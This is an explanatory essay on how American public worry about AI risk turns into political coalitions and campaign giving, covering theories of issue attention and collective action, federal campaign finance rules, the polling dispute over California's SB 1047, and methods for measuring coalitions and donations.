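# How public concern about AI risk forms into political coalitions and campaign giving

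## The steps from public worry to organised politics, and the American rules on political money

Public concern about artificial intelligence (AI) is widespread in the United States, but for years it had little effect on elections. That changed in the campaign for the November 2026 midterms, when AI companies, their investors and their critics all paid for advertising. By June 2026, political committees focused on AI had spent $43.3 million on congressional races, according to a count by the nonprofit OpenSecrets reported in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. Political scientists have long studied how public worry turns into votes and money, and AI is a recent case.

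Public worry can turn into organised politics in roughly four steps. First, people become concerned, which here means that they say, when asked, that AI is worrying or harmful. Second, the concern gains salience, meaning that it matters to them relative to other issues, especially when they vote. Third, groups organise around it. Fourth, money and votes follow. Most worries stall before completing these steps. The order can also vary, since a rich donor can fund an organisation before most people have noticed the issue, and a loud campaign can raise salience.

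### What people fear from AI, and who carries each fear

"AI risk" covers fears that have little to do with one another, and different groups carry them.

| Fear | Groups that carry it |
|---|---|
| Loss of human control over AI, up to human extinction | AI safety researchers and the nonprofits and donors near them |
| Bias and unaccountable automated decisions | AI ethics researchers, civil rights groups |
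| Job loss; software that monitors or directs workers | Unions |
| Harm to children from chatbots and fake images | Parents' groups |
| Unpaid use of creative work; digital copies of voices and faces | Writers, actors, musicians, visual artists |
| Erosion of human dignity and human relationships | Churches |
| Electricity bills, water use, noise | Neighbours of data centres, the computer warehouses that run AI |

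The rows overlap. The Hollywood writers who struck in 2023 partly over AI were artists and trade unionists at once.

Fears about AI have divided even researchers. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. Other researchers, who study the harms that AI already does, attacked the letter for dwelling on speculative ones. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces much of this quarrel to a disagreement about how likely it is that people will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control. The safety camp expects that they will, and the ethics camp thinks the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. Yet the two camps support many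 of the same policies. Bristow and colleagues also argue that a field without two tidy blocs has more "surprising validators", people whose agreement carries weight because nobody expected it. The same reasoning applies to party polarisation. When opinion on AI is not sorted along party lines, a parent in a conservative church and a unionised screenwriter can both worry about it without changing parties.

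### From concern to salience

The economist Anthony Downs gave the best-known account of why public attention comes and goes. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. A problem exists, often at its worst, while only some experts and interest groups are alarmed.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, which is also confident that somebody can fix the problem quickly.
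3. People learn what a fix would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the harm.
4. Some grow discouraged, some push the subject out of their minds, and others are simply bored. A newer issue is usually arriving by then.
5. The issue lingers in the background and now and then returns.

In the last stage attention usually stays above its starting point, because agencies and programmes founded at the peak outlive it.

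Downs thought an issue tends to go through this cycle when it has three traits. Only a minority suffers badly from the problem, usually under 15 per cent of the population. The suffering comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. And the problem is not exciting, or no longer is. AI fits the first trait fairly well, since most Americans neither live beside a data centre nor have lost a job to a machine. It also fits the second, since Michigan Public attributes the largest share of recent stock market gains to the industry, and those gains reach anyone with a retirement account. It fits the third badly, because AI keeps producing news. By these criteria, attention to AI might last longer than usual. But Downs allowed the stages to vary in length, which makes the cycle hard to use for forecasting, though easy to recognise afterwards.

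Researchers have tested Downs's issue-attention cycle many times, and Gupta and Jenkins-Smith (2015) review the results. A common criticism is that Downs neglected how new institutions can sustain attention. Peters and Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) found that organisational activity peaks during or immediately after the period of greatest public concern. If that holds for AI, advocates have a fairly short time to turn worry into agencies and statutes.

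Concern about AI also has to compete with every other issue for public attention. Such competition was the central subject of the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's 1957 address to the profession, *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, which argued that strong conflicts crowd out weak ones: "What they want more becomes the enemy of what they want less." A bigger, unrelated conflict that draws away a cause's audience is therefore a greater threat to it than its declared opponents are. A voter may dislike a candidate's record on AI and vote for that candidate anyway because of abortion or grocery prices. Polls can show a large worried majority for years while most voters put other issues first. The people who matter at this point are the issue public, the minority who care enough about one issue to follow it, vote on it or give money for it.

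### From salience to organisation

Even when many people care a great deal about an issue, they may do nothing together. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which attacked the common assumption that people with a shared interest will act on it. Let V be the value of a law to a whole group, F the fraction of that value that reaches one member, and C the cost of getting the law passed. A member who acts alone comes out ahead only if F × V is greater than C, and in a large group F is tiny. Everyone also gets the benefit whether or not they paid, so a self-interested person does best to let others pay.

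A company can have a much stronger financial incentive to fight an AI law than any one person has to support it, even if the law's total benefits exceed the company's losses. Suppose a law is worth $100 to each of 100 million people, or $10 billion in all, and would cost one company $1 billion. If a $100 donation raises the law's chance of passing by one in 100 million, the donor's expected personal benefit is a ten-thousandth of a cent. The company would break even on $10 million of lobbying if it cut the law's chance of passing by one percentage point.

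Olson's evidence included an index compiled under the federal lobbying law in the late 1940s, in which 825 of 1,247 organisations represented business. Industries organise easily because they contain few firms, each with a lot at stake. Olson argued that large groups organise when they can compel members to pay or offer them non-political benefits. The American Medical Association became strong by offering its members journals and help with malpractice suits, and lobbied as a secondary activity.

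This partly explains the table above. Unions and churches recruited their members for other reasons and can take up AI with little extra money or effort. Neighbours of a planned data centre are few, and each has much to lose. Olson listed white-collar workers among the "forgotten groups" that were too scattered to organise, and many white-collar workers now worry about AI taking their jobs.

Olson also noted an exception in a footnote about utopian movements. If someone believes success would bring an almost infinite benefit, even a tiny share of it, or a tiny increase in its probability, can justify a real sacrifice. A person who thinks AI may kill everyone is in much the same position. This may help explain why the small group worried about extinction has given so much more per person than the far larger public worried about jobs, though altruism explains it at least as well.

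There are good objections to Olson's argument. The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell pointed out in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988) that larger groups have more resources and more potential contributors, and that the evidence often shows them acting more. A cause may need only a few committed people with money, and a big group is more likely to contain them. Olson himself thought that a single industry usually wins on narrow questions where nobody else has organised, but does much less well on questions that divide the whole nation, where it has to face unions and other large organisations.

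### Allies, and the choice of arena

That limit gives the weaker side a reason to widen the dispute. Schattschneider argued that when Harry joins a fight between Tom and Dick, the fight changes whatever Harry does, because new participants almost never strengthen both sides equally. The losing side therefore tries to draw in bystanders, while the winning side would rather keep the matter private. For example, an illustrator whose pictures a company used without payment has poor odds in a private dispute, but those odds change when a legislature takes up the question.

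The level of government matters for the same reason. Schattschneider's *The Semisovereign People* (1960) gives the example, reproduced in Wikisum's *Schattschneider*, of a dispute that moves from a village of 1,000 people to a state of 3.5 million, which multiplies its scope by 3,500. American disputes over AI have centred on this choice of level, in the debate over preemption.

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. The Constitution makes valid federal statutes supreme, and Congress can decide how far each one reaches. It can set a minimum standard and let states be stricter, bar states from exceeding the federal standard, or forbid states to regulate a subject without setting any federal rule. Opponents of state AI laws say that fifty sets of rules would slow the industry and help China. Supporters answer that Congress has stalled and that the states are the only legislatures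 acting. A broad preemption clause could threaten state laws on children's chatbots, digital copies of actors and safety reporting, which gives groups with little else in common a shared reason to oppose it.

A coalition here means a set of groups with different main aims that act together on a policy. Political scientists disagree about what holds coalitions together. Sabatier (1988), in *An Advocacy Coalition Framework of Policy Change*, proposed shared beliefs. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Advocacy Coalitions* quotes a definition in which an advocacy coalition consists of officials, interest group leaders, researchers and others who share basic values and a view of the problem, and who coordinate to a "nontrivial degree" over time. Sabatier and Weible, in *The Advocacy Coalition Framework*, present the framework as a tool for problems that involve serious conflicts over goals, technical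 disputes and several levels of government, a description that fits AI well.

Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) sort the beliefs into three layers: deep convictions about values, beliefs about the policy area as a whole, and narrow opinions about particular measures. They also describe a "devil shift", in which people remember defeats better than victories and so come to see their opponents as more malicious and more powerful than they are. A weakness of the framework, which Edella Schlager pointed out in *Policy making and collective action* (1995), is that shared beliefs alone do not get people to fund an office or attend a meeting. This is the same problem Olson described.

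The economist Bruce Yandle offered a less high-minded answer in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), using the example of laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists lobby for them on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sell illegal liquor, like them because the laws shut down their competition. The two groups don't need to meet or agree. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called the theory "perhaps novel but crude", and its crudeness shows when people use it as an accusation.

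Both sides of the AI debate are open to that accusation. Critics say that a large AI company that asks for safety rules gains if smaller rivals cannot afford to comply, and Bristow and colleagues list whether AI companies profit from talk of extinction among the field's ongoing disputes. An investor who opposes state rules in the name of innovation also has a financial stake in the outcome. But Yandle's pattern looks the same from outside whether or not the company is sincere, so spotting it does not show whether a rule is good.

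The two accounts lead to different predictions. An alliance based on shared beliefs should survive a change of subject, while one based on a convenient overlap should break up when Congress offers one partner a deal.

### The rules on political money

Far more people vote than donate, because voting requires less sacrifice. Olson quotes Samuel Johnson as saying that the English would have voted to restore the exiled Stuart kings but would not have given twenty shillings to bring it about. American law limits what anyone may give to a candidate but not what people may spend independently. The Federal Election Commission's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025) lists the limits for the cycle that ended with the November 2026 midterms.

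| An individual gives to | Limit |
|---|---|
| A candidate | $3,500 per election |
| An ordinary political action committee (PAC) | $5,000 per year |
| State and local party committees | $10,000 per year, combined |
| A national party committee | $44,300 per year, plus $132,900 per year for each of its special accounts |
| A super PAC | None |

Contribution limits apply separately to primary and general elections, so one person could give a candidate $7,000 over the cycle, as Inside Political Law's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025) explains. An ordinary PAC that supports several candidates could give each of them $5,000 per election. Corporations and unions may not give to federal candidates from their own funds, though they may run PACs that collect voluntary gifts from staff or members. State races have their own rules, and some states set no limits.

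A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, and may take money from corporations and unions. It may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It mainly makes independent expenditures, meaning uncoordinated spending that urges people to vote for or against a candidate. Super PACs date from 2010, when the Supreme Court held in *Citizens United v. FEC* that the government may not limit independent spending by corporations. Then, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court struck down the limits on contributions to groups that only make independent expenditures.

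Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission. 501(c)(4) groups, nonprofits named after a section of the tax code, generally do not have to. They exist to promote social welfare, and they can lobby without limit and do some political work as long as politics is not their main purpose. They must report any independent expenditures they pay for, but they have to name only the donors who gave for political ends, and most donors can avoid stating that purpose.

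The disclosure rules have several other holes:

- A 501(c)(4) can give to a super PAC, whose report then shows the nonprofit's name and nothing about who paid the nonprofit.
- Spending shows up faster than donors do. In the last weeks before a vote a super PAC must report an independent expenditure of $1,000 or more within 24 hours. Its final donor report before the vote stops 20 days out, so voters learn who gave after that only once they have voted.
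- A nonprofit can run an advertisement that attacks a candidate's position on AI without asking anyone to vote. Outside the 30 days before a primary and the 60 days before a general election, it need not report the cost to the Commission.

Some donors disclose their gifts voluntarily. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to a political nonprofit. Records of political money on AI are therefore good for super PACs but patchy for everything else, and totals from federal filings are minimums.

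### Why safe seats are cheap

A safe seat is one that the same party wins nearly every time, so whoever wins that party's primary almost always goes to Congress. Few people vote in primaries, and those who do often don't know the candidates. They also can't choose by party, as most voters do in November, because the candidates all belong to the same one. Advertisements and endorsements can therefore have more influence in these primaries than in almost any other election.

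In a hypothetical district with 500,000 registered voters, 60,000 vote in the dominant party's primary. Five candidates split the vote, and 20,000 votes are enough to win. An issue public of 10,000 people is 2 per cent of registered voters but half of the winning total. The same 10,000 would be a small share of the vote in the general election. Low primary turnout also helps donors, because a super PAC has to reach only the likely primary voters and can spend without limit against a candidate whose own supporters can give at most $3,500 each.

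A win in one such race may also make many other politicians somewhat more cautious. Molly White, an independent researcher who criticises the technology industry, told Michigan Public that one junior member of Congress would hardly change AI law, and that the larger aim of the spending was to warn other candidates.

Campaign spending can backfire. The June 2026 primary in New York's 12th congressional district, a Democratic stronghold in Manhattan, drew more than $15 million from groups linked to OpenAI or Anthropic. Much of it paid for attacks on Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-sponsored New York's AI safety law. Shortly before the vote, Michigan Public judged that the heavy advertising on both sides had mainly made Bores better known.

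## How researchers measure concern, coalitions and donations over time

Researchers use surveys to measure concern and salience, legislative files and newspapers to identify who sided with whom, and campaign finance reports to track donations, though these reports cover only some of the money. Nobody designed these sources to track AI, and each can suggest a change that didn't happen or miss a real one.

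### New samples or the same people

Most polls on AI are repeated cross-sections, in which a pollster asks a new sample the same question each time. They track the public as a whole but not individuals. If the share of adults who worry about AI rises from 40 to 50 per cent, that could mean that 10 per cent of adults started to worry and nobody stopped. It could also mean that 30 per cent started and 20 per cent stopped, in which case many of the answers were passing moods and a campaign could not rely on them. Two cross-sections would give the same result in both cases. Only a panel, which questions the same people again, can distinguish between them and show whether the newly worried are parents, union members or people who already donate.

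Panels also measure change more precisely, because they compare each person's answers with that person's earlier ones. Precision is usually measured by the standard error, which is roughly how far an estimate tends to fall from the truth because of who happens to be sampled. With two separate samples of 1,000 people, that ten-point rise has a standard error of 2.2 points. In a panel of 1,000 where 15 per cent started worrying and 5 per cent stopped, the same rise has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

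Some people drop out of panels, and repeated questioning can change those who stay. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) reports both problems in a small interview study of AI in museums, which began with 23 participants in 2023 and had 19 left in 2026. The only two collection researchers withdrew before the 2025 round, and one of them had been among the participants most resistant to AI. Resistance then seemed to soften, perhaps partly because that person had left. The yearly interviews may also have led participants to pay more attention to AI, an effect known as panel conditioning. If the angriest members of a national panel quit, measured concern would fall even if the public were as concerned as before.

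Either design needs the same question every time, and pollsters often change their questions. *Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery* (2026) matched nine AI questions across four Pew Research Center surveys between November 2021 and August 2024, and only two of the nine appeared in as many as three surveys. One of those two was whether the growing use of AI makes people more excited or more concerned. Its average score was 2.272 in 2021 and 2.274 in 2024, even though the share answering "more concerned" grew from 37 to 51 per cent in Pew's published results. Those results reproduce the averages if 1 stands for "more excited", 2 for "more concerned" and 3 for "equally" both. The "more excited" and "equally" groups shrank by about the same amount, so the average barely changed.

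### Asking how much an issue matters

Salience is harder to measure than concern. Pollsters use several kinds of question for it, and the answers differ wildly.

Gallup asks people to name the most important problem facing the country, without offering a list, and staff sort the answers into categories. The category closest to AI, "advancement of computers/technology", stood at 1 per cent in September 2026 and below half a per cent in four of the previous six months. That September, 30 per cent named the government or poor leadership, and 13 per cent named the cost of living. Some worry about AI is probably counted in other categories. Someone who blames AI for losing their job may just say "jobs", and someone whose electricity bill rose after a data centre opened may say "prices".

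Other researchers show people a list. *How social media creators shape mass politics*, a field experiment during the 2024 US elections, twice showed participants a set of policy issues and asked which were most important to them. A list reminds people of issues they would not have thought of, and its length affects every score. If respondents pick three issues out of twelve, the average issue gets 25 per cent, which is also the chance that someone ticking boxes at random chooses AI. So 20 per cent on such a list is below average, while 5 per cent on Gallup's open question would have put AI ahead of fuel prices and healthcare in September 2026.

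Exit pollsters, who question people as they finish voting, sometimes ask whether an issue was a factor in their vote. Voters don't have to choose among issues, so they can say yes to all of them. Some may say yes because they are embarrassed to admit they never considered a serious subject. Exit polls also leave out people who didn't vote.

A voter who is angry about rent, despairs of Congress and has some worries about her daughter's chatbot might answer "the cost of living" to Gallup's open question, pick AI third from a list of twelve issues, and tell an exit pollster that AI was a factor in her vote, all without changing her mind. The open question comes closest to measuring the issue public, because people who name AI do so unprompted. The factor question gives something closer to an upper limit on the number of people a campaign on AI could reach. Advocates who want AI to look important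 will quote the factor question and their opponents the open one, so a salience figure means little without the question that produced it.

### When a small rise is real

The open question has a practical weakness for new issues, which is that very few people mention them. In a sample of 1,000, 1 per cent is ten people. To judge whether a rise between two separate samples is more than luck, a researcher divides the rise by its standard error:

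SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares in the two surveys and n is the size of each sample. Researchers treat a change as unlikely to be due to chance only if z, the result of the division, exceeds about 1.96.

Suppose the share of people mentioning AI rises from 1 to 3 per cent between two surveys of 1,000 people each. The standard error of the change is √(0.0099/1,000 + 0.0291/1,000), or 0.62 points, so z is 2 ÷ 0.62, about 3.2, and the rise is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. If the share rises from 1 to 2 per cent, the standard error is 0.54 points and z is about 1.8, so the rise falls just short of significance even though mentions have doubled. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true rise from 1 to 2 per cent, a pollster would need about 2,300 people in each survey.

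All this assumes that every answer counts equally. Polls reach too few people in some groups, such as the young or those without degrees, and give extra weight to the answers of those they do reach. Weighting corrects the mix but makes the estimate noisier, because some people's answers count much more than others'. The usual approximation for this extra noise, the design effect, is 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect.

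Two polls on SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on safety testing for the most powerful AI models, show how much the design effect can vary. Economic Security Project's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), fielded by the pollster YouGov, reports a CV of 0.37, which implies a design effect of about 1.14. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, reports a margin of error of 5.2 points for its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) of 1,000 people. An unweighted sample of that size would have a margin of 3.1 points. If weighting explains the gap, the design effect is (5.2 ÷ 3.1)², or 2.8, and the 1,000 interviews provided about as much information as 360 unweighted ones.

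| Rise in mentions, two samples of 1,000 | z, unweighted | z, design effect 1.14 | z, design effect 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 3% | 3.2 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 1% to 2% | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

With heavy weighting, even a tripling falls just short of the threshold. Gallup also rounds to whole numbers, so a published rise from 1 to 2 per cent could be a move from 1.4 to 1.6. It tracks about forty problems every month, so anyone who scans them all for a jump will sometimes find one that is due to chance. Averaging three months of polls before making the comparison helps with all of these problems, but it blurs the date on which a change began.

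### Seven polls on one bill

A sponsor's choice of wording can change a poll's result far more than sampling error does. In 2024 supporters and opponents of SB 1047 polled on it repeatedly, and support ranged from 28 to 78 per cent. That August, the magazine The American Prospect reported on a dispute over the polls, which began when the California Chamber of Commerce, an opponent of the bill, promoted a poll by the firm Bold Decision.

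*California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives the wording of that poll. Respondents first read that experts expected AI to bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. They then read that SB 1047 would create a new state agency and could expose small start-ups to fines in the tens of millions if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats", and that some people thought such rules would drive companies and jobs away. The poll included no argument for the bill. After reading these statements, 46 per cent opposed the bill and 28 per cent supported it.

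The Chamber told The American Prospect that the question came directly from the bill's language, and pointed to the bill's financial penalties. But the bill covered only developers that spent more than $100 million training a model, which excludes nearly every small start-up. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called the question a "push poll". Strictly, a push poll is a mass of calls that pose as a survey to spread an attack. Bold Decision interviewed only 1,005 people, so its poll was a real survey, though the question was loaded.

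The bill's supporters also used loaded poll questions. Economic Security Project, whose California branch co-sponsored the bill, described safety tests that could prevent attacks on the power grid and the creation of biological weapons, and mentioned no objections. The bill had the support of 78 per cent of respondents. A second question asked whether the governor should sign it, with no "not sure" option, and 80 per cent said yes. The sample also seems to have been nationwide, since YouGov weighted it by census region, while the other polls surveyed Californians.

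AIPI gave respondents arguments from both sides and got results in between. It ran one survey in July and another, *Poll*, in early August. After critics attacked these, AIPI agreed the questions for its last survey, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of AI regulation.

| Dates, 2024 | Who was behind the poll | Arguments in the question | Support | Oppose |
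|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, a co-sponsor | Not reported | 77% | Not reported |
| 9 July | AIPI | Both sides | 59% | 20% |
| 4–5 August | AIPI | Not reported | 65% | 25% |
| 9–12 August | Bold Decision, promoted by the Chamber | Against only | 28% | 46% |
| Late August | AIPI | Both sides | 70% | Not reported |
| 11–13 September | Economic Security Project | For only | 78% | 12% |
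| 13–14 September | AIPI with Dean Ball | Both sides | 62% | 25% |

The poll with Ball is the best evidence of the seven because a critic of the bill approved its wording. It found 62 per cent support, close to AIPI's earlier figures and far from the Chamber's. But support fell as respondents heard more. After a longer set of arguments, 54 per cent sided with supporters and 28 per cent with opponents. When they heard which famous people stood on each side, the split narrowed to 48 per cent against 33.

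The softness of support is even clearer in AIPI's July survey, which put different questions to the same sample. While 59 per cent supported the bill, 52 per cent wanted the governor to sign it and 47 per cent wanted their legislators to vote for it, with 38 per cent unsure. Most of these people had probably formed their view within a minute of reading about the bill. Forty-seven per cent said a legislator's support for it would make no difference to their own vote. Broad approval of a described policy is evidence of concern at most, and is weak evidence of salience.

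AIPI's figures of 59, 65, 70 and 62 per cent also make a poor time series. The rise over the summer may be real, but the wording changed in September, so we can't tell how much of that month's drop reflects a change in opinion.

### Coalitions in the record of bills

Organisations are easier to follow than voters in one respect, because many put their views on file. Federal law and most states require lobbying organisations to name the bills they work on but not the side they take. Some states require both. In *CHORUS*, Hall, Basseches and colleagues (2024) gathered about 13 million positions on bills in 17 state legislatures between 1997 and 2022. The positions come from mandatory lobbying disclosures in eight of the states and from public testimony in eleven, with two states supplying both.

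In Colorado, which has both lobbying and testimony records, 57.5 per cent of lobbying positions were neutral but only 7.3 per cent of testimony positions were. A group may file a neutral position because it is bargaining over the text or because it would rather not reveal its view. A company that dislikes a popular AI safety bill has reason to keep quiet. Anyone can testify, so private citizens dominate testimony. By Hall and colleagues' totals, testimony from Arizona and Illinois alone makes up about two-thirds of the dataset.

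To find coalitions, researchers use a stochastic block model, which sorts groups and bills into separate blocks at the same time, searching for the sorting that best predicts which groups support or oppose which bills. The model uses no information about industries. In Wisconsin, it sorted 785 groups into 136 small clusters based on their positions on 5,119 bills. One cluster held all five of the state's gun rights organisations. At the coarsest level, the clusters merged into seven coalitions, including one of unions and progressive nonprofits that often opposed another of chambers of commerce and insurers. The small clusters closely matched industry labels, and the mismatches were often informative. In Texas, renewable energy companies sided slightly more with oil companies than against them, because some bills gave incentives to both.

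CHORUS cannot show what happened on AI because its data stop in 2022, before most AI bills, and omit California and New York. It also pools all years to get stable clusters, which suits old alliances better than new ones. A researcher of AI politics would have to collect new records and fit the model separately for each period.

For Congress, researchers have built lobbying position scores by estimating whether groups support or oppose bills when lobbying records omit this. They used a language model to find signs of support or opposition in the descriptions in lobbying reports. Where it found none, a second model inferred the position from a group's links to lobbyists, legislators and other bills. This second step is less reliable, with accuracy of about 79 per cent, and it produced roughly 70 per cent of the 279,104 positions. A statistical model then places each group on a single line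 according to the bills it supports and opposes. A single line works well for groups with positions on a wide range of issues but poorly for an AI coalition that draws on both left and right, because its members would be scattered along the line.

### A small example

Three invented groups take positions on five invented bills.

| Bill | Parents' group | Union | Tech trade association |
|---|---|---|---|
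| 1. Age checks for chatbots | Support | Support | Oppose |
| 2. Notice before an algorithm fires someone | None | Support | Oppose |
| 3. Safety tests for large models | Support | Support | Oppose |
| 4. Tax breaks for data centres | Oppose | Support | Support |
| 5. Resolution for federal preemption | Oppose | Oppose | Support |

Researchers can compare each pair of groups by counting the bills on which both took a side, then working out the share on which they took the same side. The parents and the union both took sides on four bills and agreed on three (1, 3 and 5), or 75 per cent. The parents and the trade association both took sides on four and agreed on none. The union and the trade association both took sides on all five and agreed only on bill 4, because data centres mean construction jobs, so they agreed 20 per cent of the time.

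If two groups are linked only when they agree more than half the time, there are two clusters: the parents with the union, and the trade association alone. If any shared position counts as a link, the union connects everyone into one cluster. If the legislature had considered only bill 4 that year, the union would have looked like an ally of the industry. Because the clusters depend on the cut-off and on which bills came up, a convincing study shows that they hold up when both are varied. Repeating the count each year would show whether the union was moving towards one side.

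This kind of agreement does not prove that groups work together. Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists would appear in the same cluster even if they had never met.

### Coalitions in the public argument

Many disputes produce few recorded votes or positions but a great deal of talk. Leifeld (2017), in *Discourse Network Analysis*, describes a method for this. Researchers go through newspapers or hearing transcripts and code each statement for four things: the speaker, the idea, whether the speaker accepts or rejects it, and the date. Two organisations then get a link whose strength is the number of ideas on which they took the same stance:

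w(a, a′) = (ideas both accept) + (ideas both reject)

Tightly linked clusters of groups are candidate coalitions. The parents and the union in the example score 3, from bills 1, 3 and 5. A separate conflict network counts opposite stances, because two groups with no link may be opponents or may never have discussed the same thing. Leifeld generally counts each stance once, no matter how often a group repeats it, because journalists decide whom to quote and how often. Every statement has a date, so a researcher can draw the network month by month.

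The number of coalitions researchers find can depend on what they choose to code. Coding policy proposals can reveal several coalitions, while coding the reasons people give for or against a single proposal almost inevitably produces two camps, which a reader could mistake for polarisation. In *Defining artificial intelligence as a policy problem*, Lemke, Trein and Varone applied the method to 6,421 statements about AI in Germany.

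Public debate can reveal political strength that formal resources don't show. In 2005 the European Parliament rejected a directive on software patents that the European Commission, the Council and well-organised industrial interests had backed. Haunss and Leifeld, in *Political discourse networks and the conflict over software patents in Europe*, attribute the opponents' unusual win to the structure of the public debate. Malkamäki, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Complex coalitions*, compared the alliances of Finnish organisations on climate policy from 2013 to 2020 by looking at whom they shared resources with, whom they agreed with in the press, and whose posts they endorsed on social media. The three patterns were complementary but did not match. Researchers who track only public statements may therefore assume that the signatories of an open letter share a budget or strategy when they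 don't, or miss groups that share both but never appear together in public.

### What donation records show

Federal committees report their receipts to the Federal Election Commission, including the name, address, occupation and employer of anyone whose gifts to a committee total more than $200. They mostly report smaller gifts as a lump sum, but ActBlue and WinRed, the main online platforms for Democratic and Republican donors, must itemise every gift they forward.

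Campaign finance filings don't give each donor an identity number, so the same person may be Jon Smith, engineer, in one report and Jonathan A. Smith, retired, in the next. The political scientist Adam Bonica's Database on Ideology, Money in Politics, and Elections (DIME) combines federal and state records of hundreds of millions of gifts since 1979 and gives what appears to be the same donor a single identifier, so researchers can see when somebody started giving and to whom. It also places donors and candidates on a left–right scale, assuming that people give to those they agree with. That scale is of little use for studying AI politics. Someone who gives to a Republican and a Democrat because both want to regulate chatbots comes out as a centrist. The lobbying position scores have a correlation of only 0.19 with Bonica's for 218 groups that appear in both, where 1 would be a perfect match.

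The filings also don't record donors' motives. The American Prospect counted $2.7 million in donations from leading AI companies and investors to three California members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, over the members' careers. That total includes gifts from employees, and a Google engineer may well have given because of abortion or a tax bill. Money from a committee that exists only to influence AI policy is much easier to interpret, although these committees often pay for advertisements about other issues.

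Researchers often use event studies to connect donations with a cause. They take a dated event, such as the publication of an alarming open letter, estimate from earlier weeks how much donors would have given anyway, and count the excess afterwards. But giving also surges before reporting deadlines and as elections approach, so researchers can mistake a regular June 30 surge for the effect of an event in late June.

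Difference-in-differences accounts for other changes over the same period by adding a comparison group. Suppose the number of political donors per 10,000 adults rises from 40 to 70 in counties where a company announces a data centre, and from 50 to 60 in similar counties without one. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, 30 minus 10, or 20 donors per 10,000 adults. This estimate is right only if both groups of counties would have changed by the same amount without the announcements. Researchers check whether the groups moved in parallel in earlier years. Parallel trends support the assumption but don't prove it, because companies may choose sites in counties that are already changing.

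Undisclosed money can distort any of these methods. If a donor gives $10 million to a super PAC one year and $10 million to a 501(c)(4) group the next, public records show a $10 million drop in giving, though the donor gave the same amount both years. If a controversy makes donors want more privacy, this error will appear just when a researcher is trying to measure the controversy's effect on giving. Nonprofits' tax returns help only a little. They show total revenue and the grants a group makes, but the public version omits donors' names, and a return for 2026 may not appear until late 2027.

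### From one person's worry to that person's gift

None of this yet links a person's worry about AI to their donations. To do so, researchers would start with a panel survey, asking a large sample how worried they are about AI, which harm worries them and how AI ranks against other issues. With the respondents' consent, they would match names and addresses to DIME or the Commission's files, then wait through at least one election. They would also need each person's earlier donations, income, party and general interest in politics, because people who follow the news closely tend both to worry about more things and to give more money. The best test is whether giving rose more among people whose worry increased between two rounds of the survey than among similar people whose worry did not.

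Political scientists have merged surveys with contribution records to study donors in general. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used the method on AI, partly because a survey would include too few donors. If one adult in 5,000 makes a recorded gift to an AI-focused committee, a panel of 20,000 people would contain about four such donors. Researchers could find many more by starting from donor lists, but they would be interviewing people after they gave, when giving may itself have deepened their concern. A workable compromise would be to recruit people before an election from groups likely to give later, such as technology workers, past donors to related causes and neighbours of planned data centres, alongside an ordinary sample. Even then, anyone who gave only to a 501(c)(4) would look like a non-donor, so the study would probably understate how often concern leads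 to donations.

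## What climate, guns, pandemics and crypto showed about concern and donations

Before AI money reached American campaigns, political scientists had matched survey answers to donation records for politics in general and tracked giving after heat waves and shootings. In these cases public worry led to some donations, though usually not much money. The largest sums came from people and companies that were already organised.

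### Who gives, and why

Hill and Huber's *Representativeness and Motivations of the Contemporary Donorate* (2017) used a large national survey from 2012. YouGov matched 45,221 respondents to voter registration records, then searched for their names and addresses in Bonica's DIME database and found 4,432 of them. Hill and Huber could therefore compare donors and non-donors who had answered the same questions, without relying on respondents to remember whether they had given.

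Within each party, donors were richer, older, better educated and less racially diverse than other supporters. Most of these gaps were wider than those between voters and non-voters. Democratic donors were 19 points more likely to be white than other Democrats, while Democratic voters were 8 points more likely to be white than Democratic non-voters. Donors also held more extreme views than other supporters, even those who voted in primaries. On a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the median Democratic donor was at −0.73 and the median Democratic non-donor at −0.42. The Republican figures were 0.59 and 0.39.

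Hill and Huber argue that people give when they see a lot at stake. Suppose the two parties stand at −1 and 1 on a left–right line, and a voter at x dislikes a policy by the square of its distance from x. What the voter stands to lose if the wrong party wins is then

|(x − 1)² − (x + 1)²| = 4|x|

A voter at 0 loses nothing either way, a voter at −1 loses 4, and a voter at −2 loses 8. Survey respondents who saw a bigger difference of this kind were more likely to give. About 7 per cent of Republicans were donors, and a conservative Republican who placed the Democrats at the far left was 2.3 percentage points more likely to give than one who felt equally distant from both parties. Neither being extreme nor feeling close to one's own party explained giving by itself. The survey can't establish cause and effect, because people who have just given money may persuade themselves that the other side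 is worse than they had thought.

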